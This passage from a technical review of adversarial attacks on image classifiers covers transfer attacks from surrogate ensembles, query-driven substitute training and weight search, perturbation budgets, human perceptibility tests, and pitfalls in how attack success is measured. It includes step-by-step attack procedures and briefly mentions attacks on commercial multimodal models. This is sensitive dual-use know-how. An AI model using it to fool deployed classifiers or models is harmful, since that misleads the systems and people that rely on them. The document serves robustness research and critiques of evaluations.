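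In Wang and colleagues' targeted tests, which used 300 steps, the logit attack succeeded against VGG-16 on 22.8% of images. It succeeded on only 57.2% against ResNet-50, its own surrogate, possibly because raising the target label's score does nothing to lower the others. The benchmark doesn't include a plain cross-entropy attack on one surrogate, so its results don't show how much the logit loss itself helps.

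All the attacks in the next table used ResNet-50. The first four have untargeted versions in the same benchmark, and the last three are specifically for chosen target labels.

| Attack | VGG-16, untargeted | VGG-16, targeted | ViT, targeted | ResNet-50, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2T | 95.1% | 80.5% | 41.5% | 100% |
| BSR | 96.8% | 27.2% | 4.4% | 100% |
| DeCoWA | 98.7% | 20.7% | 7.2% | 100% |
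| OPS | 98.8% | 19.7% | 13.0% | 84.4% |
| Everywhere | – | 64.2% | 23.0% | 99.8% |
| CFM | – | 54.2% | 21.6% | 99.1% |
| SU | – | 6.2% | 0.9% | 100% |

Four methods performed almost equally in untargeted tests on VGG-16 but very differently in targeted tests. SU is the clearest case of overfitting to the surrogate. It optimizes the whole image together with a random crop from it, so that both produce similar features and the target label. It succeeded on every image against its surrogate but on only one in sixteen against VGG-16.

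The Everywhere attack is meant to place evidence for the target in every region of the image, because victim models attend to different regions. CFM mixes features of ordinary photographs into the surrogate's layers during the attack, so the target's features must be strong enough to outweigh the competing content. Wang and colleagues call Everywhere the state of the art among input transformations and say that methods designed for targeting generally do better. But in their table, L2T, a general-purpose method, has the highest average over the thirteen systems, 56.6% compared with 41.3% for Everywhere.

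Plain averaging over an ensemble fooled ResNet-50, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 on at least about 99% of images, but it fooled each transformer on at most 0.9%. The much higher rates in the scaling study came from a larger and more varied ensemble that included transformers. The target labels in that study may also have been easier, because ImageNet divides broad categories such as "bird" into many classes.

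Against the adversarially trained network, all but one of the targeted attacks succeeded on at most 0.3% of images. Untargeted success rates were at least 38%, but the weakest attacks did nearly as well as most of the stronger ones. Many of the untargeted successes are therefore probably images that the network misclassifies without any attack, and such mistakes rarely match a chosen target label.

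The exception was OPS, with 45.2%. It also reached between 36% and 70% on the other four defenses, well above its 19.7% on undefended VGG-16. The text accompanying the tables says that all the attacks had limited effect on defenses, which doesn't fit OPS's results. Until another group repeats the experiment, it's hard to know whether the effect is real or a measurement error.

### Training a substitute on the victim's answers

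Some victims answer queries, and an attacker can use the answers to build a better surrogate. Biggio and colleagues' attacker did this in 2013 by labeling 100 files with the victim. Papernot and colleagues developed the idea for neural networks in 2017, in a procedure that also chooses which inputs to ask about:

1. Collect a small set of inputs for the task and ask the victim for their labels.
2. Train a substitute network on those labels.
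3. For each input, use the substitute's gradient to find the direction in which its score for that label changes fastest, and create a new input a short distance away.
4. Ask the victim to label the new inputs, add them to the set and retrain.
5. After several rounds, run a white-box attack on the substitute and send the result to the victim.

The third step places new inputs where the label is likely to change, so the attacker learns more about the victim's decision boundary from each query than from a query on a random input. If each round doubles the set, 100 inputs become 6,400 after six rounds. Each input needs a query, but the attacker can then use the substitute for any number of attacks without further queries.

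Training from scratch in this way is practical for simple tasks but hard for a classifier with 1,000 classes. Later methods start from public networks. One trains a general "simulator" from several surrogates, but Cai and colleagues think this takes too much computation for large datasets. Others update existing surrogates with the victim model's outputs, which they say brings only very slight improvements.

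### Tuning the weights with a few queries

Cai and colleagues leave the surrogates alone and use queries only to adjust their weights. Their method, BASES, begins with equal weights and runs a PGD attack on the weighted loss. If the resulting image doesn't fool the victim, the search proceeds one surrogate at a time:

1. Raise that surrogate's weight by a fixed amount, rescale all the weights to add up to 1, and compute a new adversarial image.
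2. Do the same with the weight lowered.
3. Send both images to the victim and keep the weights that gave the lower loss on the target label.
4. Move on to the next surrogate, and stop as soon as any image succeeds.

With 20 surrogates, the search has 20 dimensions, compared with more than 150,000 if it worked on the pixels of a 224 × 224 image. The computation moves to the attacker's own computer, where preparing each query took about 18 seconds on an RTX 2080 Ti.

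The table compares targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-like photographs at 16/255. GFCS and TREMBA also combine surrogates with queries.

| Victim | BASES | GFCS | TREMBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 95.9% with 3.0 queries | 89.1% with 101 | 89.2% with 92 |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.4% with 1.8 | 95.2% with 76 | 90.5% with 70 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 99.7% with 1.8 | 92.9% with 86 | 85.1% with 100 |

An average of 1.8 queries means that most attacks succeeded on the first image, before the search had changed any weight. Much of the advantage must therefore come from the ensemble. BASES had 20 surrogates, while GFCS normally uses four. The 20 included VGG-13 and VGG-16 for the attack on VGG-19, two DenseNets for DenseNet-121 and a larger ResNeXt for ResNeXt-50.

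The search seemed to matter more on VGG-19, where success rose from 54% at the first query to 96% after 50. But 50 attempts would help an attacker even if the victim's scores didn't guide them. If each of the 49 later images had an independent 5% chance of working, success would also rise from 54% to about 96%. Attempts on one photograph aren't independent, so only a test with unguided attempts can show how much the guidance adds.

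A second experiment in the same paper comes close to such a test. Cai and colleagues ran the search against VGG-19, saved the sequence of images, and sent it in order to six other classifiers that returned only a label. These labels did not influence the images and were used only to check whether each attack had succeeded. The images fooled five of the six classifiers almost every time. On the sixth, a large vision transformer, the success rate rose from 18% to 63% over the sequence.

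In an untargeted attack at 12/255, BASES also changed the top label that Google's Cloud Vision service gave to 91 of 100 photographs, using an average of 2.9 queries.

### TransferBench: guided queries against plain retries

*TransferBench*, a NeurIPS benchmark by Brau, Pintor and colleagues (2025), tested whether using the victim's answers to refine the attack is necessary. It ran ensemble attacks in 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and included baselines without this refinement, such as averaging the surrogates with equal weights. It found that refinement offered little to no benefit.

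In a conference poster, Brau and colleagues from the same group make the stronger claim that refining the weights never beat the equal-weight average, and that an attacker who queried only to check for success did better than one who also updated the weights. An attacker can still use queries to learn when to stop, but the scores that BASES and similar methods collect appear to add nothing more. This finding fits Cai and colleagues' replay experiment well.

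The choice of surrogates had a much larger effect. Success was high when the surrogates resembled the victim and fell sharply when they came from other architecture families. Earlier comparisons had not separated this effect from the quality of the method, because even the number of surrogates ranged from three to 20 in Brau and colleagues' list of compared attacks.

Earlier tests had also mostly used weak victims. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) argue that conclusions about black-box attacks drawn from tests on weak defenses don't hold for the more robust networks on RobustBench. Brau and colleagues included robust victims as a separate scenario and describe attacking them as an open problem.

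## How large a change is allowed: the perturbation budget

An ordinary image file stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. Networks usually work with these numbers divided by 255, so an L∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each stored number by up to 8, about 3% of the full range. The attacker chooses the change separately for each color in each pixel. For example, a mid-grey pixel stored as (128, 128, 128) can become any color whose three numbers lie between 120 and 136.

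### Customary budgets and conversions

White-box tests usually allow 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, as the RobustBench leaderboard does. Transfer attacks on ImageNet usually allow 16/255. These values largely follow precedent. Kurakin and colleagues ran iterated FGSM at 16/255 in 2016, and Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network dates from 2017. Zhao and colleagues adopt 16/255 as common practice. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) calls 8/255 typical. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) also allows 16/255 in its attacks on commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

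An L∞ budget also limits the L2 norm. If all d input values change by the full ε, the squared changes add up to dε², so

$$\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon\sqrt d$$

A 224 × 224 color image has 150,528 values, and 8/255 times the square root of that number is about 12.2. A 32 × 32 color image has 3,072 values, and the same calculation gives about 1.74.

Papers also report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares the mean squared change with the square of the full brightness range, in decibels. With pixels between 0 and 1, a full-size change everywhere has a mean square of ε², so the PSNR can't fall below

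$$10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}=-20\log_{10}\varepsilon$$

This doesn't depend on the size of the image. Each doubling of the budget lowers it by about 6 dB.

| Customary use | L∞ budget | Image size | Largest L2 norm | Lowest PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 32 × 32 | 1.74 | 30.1 dB |
| White-box, ImageNet | 4/255 | 224 × 224 | 6.1 | 36.1 dB |
| Transfer, ImageNet | 16/255 | 224 × 224 | 24.3 | 24.0 dB |

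The conversion works only from L∞ to L2. An attacker with an L2 budget of 12.2 could turn a 7 × 7 block of black pixels white in a 224 × 224 photograph, a change with an L2 norm of 12.1. In a 32 × 32 image, a budget of 1.74 is enough to turn one black pixel white. Both changes far exceed an L∞ limit of 8/255.

### Why equal norms can look different

The norms and the PSNR depend only on how large the changes are, so rearranging the changes over the image leaves these measures unchanged. Adding 8/255 to every value brightens the picture slightly, while adding it to half of the values and subtracting it from the rest produces grain with the same L∞ and L2 norms.

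How visible a change is also depends on the original image. *VIP* (2025), which uses adversarial attacks to protect image content from vision-language models, attributes visibility largely to texture, since changes show most in uniform areas. In its tests, an attack with no fixed budget produced better-looking images than one with an L∞ limit of 0.2 (51/255).

Zhao and colleagues compared PGD with 23 transfer attacks at 16/255, using PSNR and four other measures:

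- SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images, and is 1 if they are identical.
- ΔE is a color difference, computed with a formula designed to match human perception.
- LPIPS is the distance between the features that a trained network extracts from the two images.
- FID compares the features of a whole set of altered images with those of the originals.

Higher PSNR and SSIM mean a less visible change, as do lower values of the other three metrics. The table covers PGD and six of the transfer attacks. RFA computes its perturbations on an adversarially trained surrogate, and GAPF and BIA are trained generators.

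| Attack | PSNR | SSIM | ΔE | LPIPS | FID | Success on DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 28.1 | 0.714 | 0.662 | 0.175 | 34 | 79.6% |
| DI | 28.0 | 0.713 | 0.666 | 0.176 | 66 | 99.0% |
| Momentum | 24.9 | 0.576 | 0.901 | 0.290 | 48 | 85.7% |
| FIA | 26.5 | 0.647 | 0.755 | 0.225 | 140 | 97.5% |
| RFA | 24.5 | 0.751 | 0.906 | 0.226 | 60 | 77.7% |
| GAPF | 25.4 | 0.641 | 0.846 | 0.250 | 215 | 99.6% |
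| BIA | 24.6 | 0.537 | 0.883 | 0.400 | 230 | 97.1% |

All of the 23 transfer attacks except RFA scored worse than PGD on every measure. RFA had a better SSIM than PGD, probably because its smooth perturbations preserve the structure of the image, but its PSNR and ΔE were among the worst. The ranking of the attacks therefore depends on the measure.

Part of the difference comes from how much of the budget each attack uses. Both attacks had a limit of 16/255. PGD's PSNR of 28.1 corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 10/255, while the momentum attack's PSNR of 24.9 corresponds to about 14.6/255.

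Zhao and colleagues conclude that stealthier attacks may transfer less well. That holds for the generators, but DI is a clear counterexample. It raised success on DenseNet-121 by 19 points over PGD with almost no change in four of the five measures. Momentum raised success by only six points and changed the images much more visibly.

Absolute values of these measures are hard to interpret. *RAID* (2025), a dataset of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, has an average LPIPS of 0.09 at 8/255, 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255. Its documentation doesn't describe the changes at any of these levels as imperceptible. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) measured LPIPS for harmless edits as well as attacks. Resaving an image as a nearly lossless JPEG gave 0.006, and cropping two pixels and resizing gave 0.074, slightly more than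 the 0.067 of an attack at 8/255. But a tiny crop moves every edge slightly without adding any grain, so similar scores don't mean the two changes look equally natural.

### What people notice

Tests of whether people can detect perturbations give very different results, even at the same budget. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), volunteers trying to pick out altered photographs of faces did no better than chance at 4/255. Redgrave and Czajka showed bird photographs to 330 people, who recognized most of the altered ones at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255. They almost always missed changes of 1/255.

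Redgrave and Czajka suggest that perturbations of 8/255 may be too noticeable for an attack to count as truly successful. But their participants had good conditions for spotting them, because they saw examples beforehand, knew what to look for, and could compare versions, having seen each photograph in its original form and at four budgets.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) found much lower detection rates for its own attack, M-Attack-V2. Participants sorted 25 altered and 25 clean images, and labeled 27.4% of the altered ones as perturbed at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255. The attack, images and instructions all differed from those in the bird study, so we can't tell which explains the gap.

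The same paper compared four attacks at 16/255. Each participant saw ten images from each attack and had to choose the 20 that looked most altered.

| Attack | Share chosen as altered |
|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 84% |
| SSA-CWA | 54% |
| M-Attack, M-Attack-V2 | About 30% each |

These figures only compare the attacks with each other. All 40 images were altered and everyone had to choose half of them, so the four rates average 50% whatever the attacks look like. A rate of 30% means that the images looked better than AnyAttack's, not that 70% would pass unnoticed. Still, the rates differ widely at a single budget, which confirms that the L∞ norm doesn't capture much of what people see.

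Zhao and colleagues also asked ten graduate students who knew about adversarial examples to compare 3,000 pairs of images made from ten photographs. The students said which image in each pair had the higher quality or whether the two were similar. The generators' images were rated worst, in line with most of the computed measures.

A program may detect a change that people miss. Zhao and colleagues trained a small network to identify which of 24 attacks had produced an altered image. Given only that image, the network was right 60% of the time, compared with 4% for guessing.

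### Reading a curve of success against budget

Measuring attack success at a single budget gives one point on a curve, and the rest of the curve can change the conclusion. The curve starts at ε = 0, where the attacker changes nothing. Success at that point equals the model's ordinary error rate if the test counts all images, or zero if it counts only images that the model classified correctly. A perfect white-box attack cannot do worse as the budget grows, because every perturbation within 4/255 is also within 8/255. Once success is close to 100%, the curve can no longer separate strong attacks from weak ones.

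Redgrave and Czajka measured robust accuracy at four budgets with AutoAttack. SIP-AT, their variant of adversarial training, leaves the most important pixels of each training image unperturbed.

| Network | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 93.6% | 37.5% | 5.6% | 0.03% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 83.9% | 80.1% | 76.0% | 66.3% | 45.5% |
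| CIFAR-10, SIP-AT | 86.1% | 81.3% | 75.7% | 63.0% | 36.5% |
| Birds, ordinary training | 73.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two ordinary networks fail completely at 8/255, so testing them at that budget would show nothing else about them. Of the two defended networks, SIP-AT does better at 1/255 and standard adversarial training does better from 2/255 upwards, so the better defense depends on the budget that matters in the application.

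The bird classifier's accuracy collapsed at a budget of 1/255, where the CIFAR-10 network still classified more than a third of its images correctly. One likely reason is image size. The bird photographs measure 224 × 224 pixels, so a budget of 1/255 allows a perturbation with an L2 norm of up to 1.52, seven times the maximum for a CIFAR-10 image. Telling 200 species of birds apart is also harder than sorting pictures into ten broad classes.

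Transfer attacks usually need a larger budget. To first order, and under an L2 limit, a transfer attack achieves only a share cos θ of the white-box increase in loss, where θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. To reach the same loss, it needs

$$\varepsilon_{\text{transfer}}\approx\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{white-box}}}{\cos\theta}$$

With a cosine of 0.2, that is five times the white-box budget. The approximation gets worse as the budget grows, so this is only a rough guide.

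*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang et al.) tested the same attacks at two budgets, with ResNet-50 as the source model and only images that every model classified correctly before the attack. The transfer columns show averages over three ordinary networks.

| Attack | White-box, 4/255 | White-box, 16/255 | Transfer, 4/255 | Transfer, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100% | 100% | 2.8% | 6.2% |
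| BFA | 99.8% | 100% | 6.9% | 51.4% |
| MEF | 100% | 100% | 8.6% | 49.4% |
| OPS | 96.4% | 99.8% | 14.3% | 71.9% |

White-box success barely changes between these budgets because it is already near its maximum, while transfer success can still rise a lot. Attacks that aim for a chosen label need an even larger budget to transfer. Targeted OPS transferred on 0.3% of images at 4/255 and 11.7% at 16/255.

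Wang and colleagues recommend a limit of 4/255 for untargeted tests because a change of 16/255 may simply damage the image. They keep 16/255 for targeted tests, where general damage rarely produces the label the attacker wants.

Changing the budget can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on DenseNet-121, the generator CDA and the resizing attack DI did almost equally well at 16/255, succeeding on 99.2% and 99.0% of images. At 8/255, CDA succeeded on only 45.4% and DI on 91.6%.

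### A medical-imaging study with a flat curve

Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) report nearly flat curves in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*. They ran seven attacks on seven networks, using four sets of medical images (tissue samples, skin lesions, retinas and chest X-rays). Each attack was either white-box or a transfer between networks of the same family.

| Networks and attack | Range of success from 2/255 to 32/255 |
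|---|---|
| Convolutional, white-box | 93.1% to 94.1% |
| Convolutional, transfer | 75.5% to 79.0% |
| Transformers, white-box | 99.5% to 100% |
| Transformers, transfer | 91.4% to 92.8% |

Curl and colleagues also found almost no correlation between attack success and SSIM, PSNR or L2 norm. They conclude that success and perturbation size measure different aspects of an attack, and that this is due to how researchers define success rather than to peculiarities of particular models.

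Saturation is a simpler explanation for the white-box curves. Redgrave and Czajka's undefended networks had also lost nearly all their accuracy by 2/255, and a curve that starts at 99.5% can barely rise. But the transfer curve for convolutional networks starts at 75.5%, so it could still rise substantially. It would also be extraordinary for plain attacks to transfer that well at 2/255, given that the best attack in Wang and colleagues' tests reached 14.3% at twice that budget.

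Errors that the networks make without any attack could explain the transfer curves. Curl and colleagues count any wrong answer after the attack as a success, even on images the network already got wrong, and they don't report accuracy on clean images. They used networks trained on ImageNet without fine-tuning them on the medical images, so the networks never learned to tell the medical classes apart. Random guessing would be wrong 89% of the time on the nine kinds of tissue, 86% on the seven kinds of skin lesion and 80% on the five retinal classes.

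A small calculation shows how much this can hide. Let e be the clean error rate and s the attack's success on images that the network first got right. If wrong answers stay wrong, the reported success rate is

$$e+(1-e)\,s$$

Suppose e is 75%. If s, the attack's real effect, rises eightfold from 2% at the smallest budget to 16% at the largest, the reported rate looks nearly flat, rising only from 75.5% to 79.0%. This is exactly the range in the table.

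Other results in the study fit this explanation. Six of the seven attacks had nearly identical transfer rates, between 80.5% and 81.4%, although single-step FGSM, momentum and variance tuning differ widely in other tests. The seventh, an ensemble attack, reached 92.3%, but it combined gradients from all the networks in a family, apparently including the victim, which would make it largely a white-box attack. The transformers misclassified 100% of the chest X-rays under both white-box and transfer attacks, as one would expect if they had already misclassified them before the attack.

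The missing correlations follow from the flat curves, so they add little independent evidence. The rank correlation of −1 between PSNR and L2 norm follows from their definitions, since for images of the same size either can be calculated from the other.

Clean accuracy for each network would probably settle the matter. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026), a study of transfer attacks on models that classify brain-wave recordings, gives the accuracy before and after the attack, and its curve does slope. Average accuracy fell by 16.3 points at a budget of 0.05, from about 65.6% to 49.4%, and then to 41.4% at 0.10 and 35.9% at 0.20. (These budgets apply to electrical signals, so they aren't comparable with pixel values.)

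Curl and colleagues are right that a success rate alone is a poor measure of how visible an attack is or how much effort it takes, and the equal-budget comparisons above support this claim. But their flat curves are weak evidence for it, and they don't rule out that a larger budget helps an attacker.

### Patches, printed objects and text

Some attacks make a large change in a small area. A patch of 50 × 50 pixels covers 5% of a 224 × 224 image, and the attacker may set those pixels to any value. Changing an area of that size from black to white produces a perturbation with an L∞ norm of 1 and an L2 norm of about 87, seven times the largest L2 norm that an L∞ budget of 8/255 permits. An L0 budget is more useful here because it limits the area changed, but it does not distinguish a garish square from a faint blemish of the same size.

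Two patch attacks can therefore differ greatly in visibility. *IAP* (2025) chooses the position and colors of its patch to make it hard to see. In a test, 28 people with a background in machine learning compared clean and altered versions of the same image side by side. They could pick one as altered or answer that both looked clean. They correctly identified the altered image in 4.2% of pairs for IAP and 94.5% for another patch method, MPGD.

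With a printed object, the attacker controls the print but not the pixels in a photograph of it. A sticker that fills 50 × 50 pixels from one meter away fills about 25 × 25 from two meters, so its L0 size drops to about a quarter. Lighting and viewing angle also change the pixel values. A more sensible budget limits the object itself, for instance the area of the sticker or the colors a printer can produce. The attacker then has to find a design that works across many views, which they can do by averaging gradients over simulated distances, angles and lighting.

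Text has no equivalent of a budget of 8/255, because a letter can't change by 3%. The usual substitute is to count the characters or words that differ, much as Biggio and colleagues proposed for spam, but this count is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Changing one letter of "the payment is now due" to make "the payment is not due" reverses the meaning, while replacing every word of a film review with a synonym may preserve it.

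## How success and transfer are measured

Two research groups can run the same attack on the same victim model and both correctly report different success rates, such as 30% and 44%. They may have divided by the number of images in different sets, or counted different model outputs as successes.

### Four results from one experiment

Suppose a victim model misclassifies 200 of 1,000 clean images. Under an untargeted attack, it still misclassifies those 200 and also misclassifies 240 of the other 800, for a total of 440 errors. The attacker computed the perturbations on a surrogate model that had classified all 800 of those images correctly. The perturbations fooled the surrogate on 760 of the 800, and these 760 include 235 of the victim's 240 new errors.

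| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate after the attack | 440 / 1,000 | 44% |
| Success on initially correct images | 240 / 800 | 30% |
| Fall in accuracy | 80% − 56% | 24 points |
| Conditional transfer rate | 235 / 760 | 30.9% |

The error rate measures how often the system is wrong under attack, whatever the reason. The success rate on initially correct images isolates the effect of the attack. The fall in accuracy counts the same 240 images but divides by all 1,000, so it can never exceed the clean accuracy. If a victim starts at 40% accuracy, even an attack that always succeeds lowers it by only 40 points.

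The conditional transfer rate measures how often a perturbation that worked on the surrogate also works on the victim. It excludes the attack's failures on the surrogate, so it can make a weak attack look better than it is. For example, if an attack fools the surrogate on 80 of the 800 images, and the victim on 40 of those 80 and no others, its conditional rate is 50%, but it succeeds on only 5% of the images the victim initially classified correctly.

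Rearranging the formula used earlier for the medical-imaging study gives the success on initially correct images, s, from the error rate after the attack, r, and the clean error rate, e:

$$s=\frac{r-e}{1-e}$$

In the example, this gives (0.44 − 0.20)/0.80, or 30%. The formula assumes that answers that were wrong before the attack stay wrong after it. If the attack also corrected 20 of the 200 original errors, r would be 42% and the formula would give 27.5%, although the true figure would still be 30%.

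Attacks sometimes correct a classifier's errors. Zhao and colleagues tested NRP, a network trained to remove perturbations before classification. With NRP in place, the classifier mislabeled 9.8% of clean images but only 2.0% of images altered by GAP, an attack that uses a trained generator. NRP was trained on similar perturbations, so it may work better on altered images than on clean ones.

Some tests have no correct labels to compare with the model's output. Google's Cloud Vision service uses different labels from ImageNet, so the same group counted any change in the service's top label as a success. In the example above, if the attack also moved 50 of the 200 misclassified images from one wrong label to another, this rule would give 290 successes in 1,000, or 29%.

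Targeted success rates hardly need correcting because, as noted earlier, a victim's ordinary errors rarely match the target label.

### Errors that were there before the attack

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the source of most of the single-surrogate results above, defines the attack success rate over a set $\mathcal{A}$ of adversarial examples as

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{i}\mathbb{1}\big(f(x_i')\neq y_i\big)$$

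where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the victim's answer is wrong and 0 otherwise. This is the error rate in the first row of the table. It counts every wrong answer, including those that the victim would have given without an attack.

As noted earlier, many of the untargeted successes on the benchmark's adversarially trained model are probably such errors. Success rates on this model were 39.7% for iterated FGSM, 40.6% for momentum and 41.9% for variance tuning. On the undefended VGG-16, they ranged from 36.5% to 70.8%, so iterated FGSM appears to work better against the defended model than the undefended one.

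The benchmark doesn't report the defended model's clean accuracy, but its results suggest an upper limit on the clean error rate. The lowest error rate under any untargeted attack was 38.4%, for a generator called ADA. If images the model misclassifies without an attack stay misclassified under one, the clean error rate can't be higher than that. It is probably close to 38.4%, because attacks of very different strength produced error rates within a few points of each other. A clean error rate of 38.4% would account for about 95% of the 40.6% error rate under the momentum attack.

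The documentation of *TransferAttack*, the software behind the benchmark, describes a test set of 1,000 photographs that the adopted models classify correctly. The 2026 paper names a different set of 1,000 images and doesn't mention filtering them this way. If a filter had covered the defended model, its clean error would be zero and the attack would have caused all of the 40% error. But that would mean iterated FGSM fooled an adversarially trained network on 39.7% of images and the vision transformer ViT on only 7.5%, which is hard to believe.

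Counting only the images that the model classified correctly before the attack changes how the attacks compare. With a clean error of 38.4%, momentum would succeed on 3.6% of these images, block shuffling (BSR) on 10.4%, OPS on 36.5% and DRA on 52.6%. BSR's reported rate is about a tenth higher than momentum's (44.8% versus 40.6%), but its success rate on the initially correct images would be nearly three times as high.

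The benchmark's averages contain the same errors. Another defended model, which uses randomized smoothing, had an error rate of 26.2% under iterated FGSM and 27.4% under momentum, so it probably has a high clean error too. Iterated FGSM's average of 27.7% comes from thirteen error rates. The surrogate contributes 99.6 of the 359.5 total points, and the two defended models contribute 65.9. The other ten systems average 19.4%.

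Zhao and colleagues also count every wrong answer, but they report clean accuracy, so the formula above can correct their results. The table does this for two of the defenses they tested. DiffPure is a purifier that adds random noise to an image, then uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove both the noise and the perturbation. The CDA attack uses a trained generator, and the RFA attack uses an adversarially trained surrogate.

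| Attack at 16/255 | Adversarial training, reported | Adversarial training, corrected | DiffPure, reported | DiffPure, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | – | 8.3% | – |
| PGD | 22.1% | 0% | 13.1% | 5% |
| DI | 22.9% | 1% | 16.1% | 9% |
| CDA | 26.0% | 5% | 62.0% | 59% |
| RFA | 62.0% | 51% | 69.4% | 67% |
| Average of all 25 attacks and variants | 25.0% | 4% | 24.5% | 18% |

DiffPure and the adversarially trained model are equally good defenses by the average reported rate. After the correction, attacks succeed about five times as often against DiffPure, but the adversarially trained model makes many more errors on ordinary images. A user who mainly wants few wrong answers might therefore see little difference between the two, even though the difference is large for someone studying the attacks.

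### How much of a difference is chance

A success rate measured on a sample of images has a margin of error. For a rate s on n images, the usual approximate 95% interval is

$$s\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

If an attack succeeds on 30% of 800 images, the 95% confidence interval is about ±3 points, or 27% to 33%. For a success rate near 50%, it is ±1.4 points with 5,000 images and ±10 points with 100.

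The Cloud Vision test used only 100 images per attack. PGD changed the top label on 55% of its images and DI on 65%, a difference that could be chance with samples of that size. The generator GAPF changed the top label on 94%, which is clearly higher than PGD's rate.

When two attacks are tested on the same images, the margin of error for the difference between their success rates depends on how often they disagree. Suppose attack A succeeds on 240 of 800 images and attack B on 264, a difference of three percentage points. If A alone succeeds on 10 images and B alone on 34, the margin of error is about ±1.6 points, so B is probably better. If A alone succeeds on 150 and B alone on 174, the margin is about ±4.4 points, and the difference may be due to chance. The success rates are the same in both cases, so a reader can't distinguish the cases from the rates alone.

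Zhao and colleagues repeated their tests five times on 1,000 images. Sixteen attacks gave identical results every time because they involve no randomness, and the standard deviation for the other seven was at most 1.3 points. These repeats show how much the attacks vary between runs, but not how much the results would change with other images or victim models.

### Equal copies and enough steps

Developers often compared a new attack that averaged gradients over several copies of the image with an older one that used a single copy. With Inception v3 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the victim, variance tuning with 20 copies succeeded on 68.6% of images, and DI with one copy succeeded on 65.4%. When Zhao and colleagues also ran DI with 20 copies, it succeeded on 76.5%.

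DI ranked first among the five input attacks in their study when all five used the same number of copies. The 2026 benchmark seems to contradict this, since it ranks Admix well above DI. The next table compares the two sets of results. Both studies used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255.

| Attack | 2026 benchmark, VGG-16 | Zhao and colleagues, VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|
| DI (2019) | 71.0% | 99.1% |
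| TI (2019) | 57.9% | 96.1% |
| SI (2020) | 70.2% | 85.6% |
| Variance tuning (2021) | 70.8% | 92.5% |
| Admix (2021) | 79.9% | 83.5% |

The two studies differ slightly in their victim models and more in their attack settings. The 2026 benchmark ran ten steps and added momentum to every attack. Zhao and colleagues ran 50 steps with five copies for each attack and no momentum. DI gained 28 points from the change of settings and Admix gained fewer than four, which reversed their order.

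The number of copies probably explains much of DI's gain. The benchmark appears to run DI with one resized copy per step, since it lists a separate attack, DEM, that averages over several copies with different resizing factors. DEM averaged 68.1% over the thirteen systems, compared with at most 56.6% for the five attacks in the table. So the newer results support the finding that DI's random resizing beats the attacks published in the two years after it, provided that the attack averages over several resized copies.

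The finding doesn't extend to even later attacks. BSR, L2T and OPS, none of which was in the earlier study, all beat DEM in the benchmark. It is less clear how much of their lead comes from better transformations and how much from extra computation. OPS averages over 200 copies per step in the timing tests described earlier, and neither study gave DI that many.

The number of steps can also determine which attack does best in a comparison. The early peak of the momentum attacks, described earlier, appeared with four surrogates, and also when the victim was a vision transformer. Attacks that transform the image, target features or modify the surrogate had not leveled off after ten steps, so the group ran those for 50. Stopping every attack after ten steps therefore favors the momentum attacks, while running every attack for much longer may disadvantage them.

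Their remedy is to plot success against the number of steps, which shows whether an attack was still improving or already declining when the test ended. The curves can also change with the attack's goal. In targeted tests, success rates for ordinary and Nesterov momentum peaked early below 3% and then declined, while the variant that looks ahead along only the latest gradient eventually reached 9.4%.

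Even this study makes an unequal comparison. Its main table lists ResNet-50 as the surrogate, but the list of settings shows that four of the five generators were trained against ResNet-152, a deeper network. This difference may partly explain the generators' strong results.

### Transfer attacks on eleven defenses

Zhao and colleagues ran their 23 attacks against eleven defenses: three that alter the image before classification, three purifying networks, three adversarially trained models, Cloud Vision, and PubDef, a model trained specifically to resist transfer attacks. No attack was best against all of them, and the attacks' results differed most against the purifying networks.

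CDA, for example, produces smooth, large-scale patterns. NRP learned to remove such patterns and held the error rate under CDA to 3.9%, but the error rate was 93.3% under one of the momentum attacks, which produces fine-grained noise. DiffPure uses fine-grained noise in its own process, so it removed most ordinary perturbations but left many of the smooth ones in place.

The DiffPure paper reported better white-box robustness than adversarial training. The transfer attacks CDA and RFA produced error rates of 62.0% and 69.4% against DiffPure, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that DiffPure gives a false sense of security.

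A transfer attack shows that a white-box search was poor only if it stays within the same perturbation budget, and the transfer attacks on DiffPure may have exceeded it. The tests allowed 16/255, while white-box tests on ImageNet usually allow 4/255. Only four of the 25 attacks and variants pushed DiffPure's error rate above 30%. The results show that DiffPure has a serious weakness to smooth perturbations at a large budget, but not that its reported robustness at a smaller budget was wrong.

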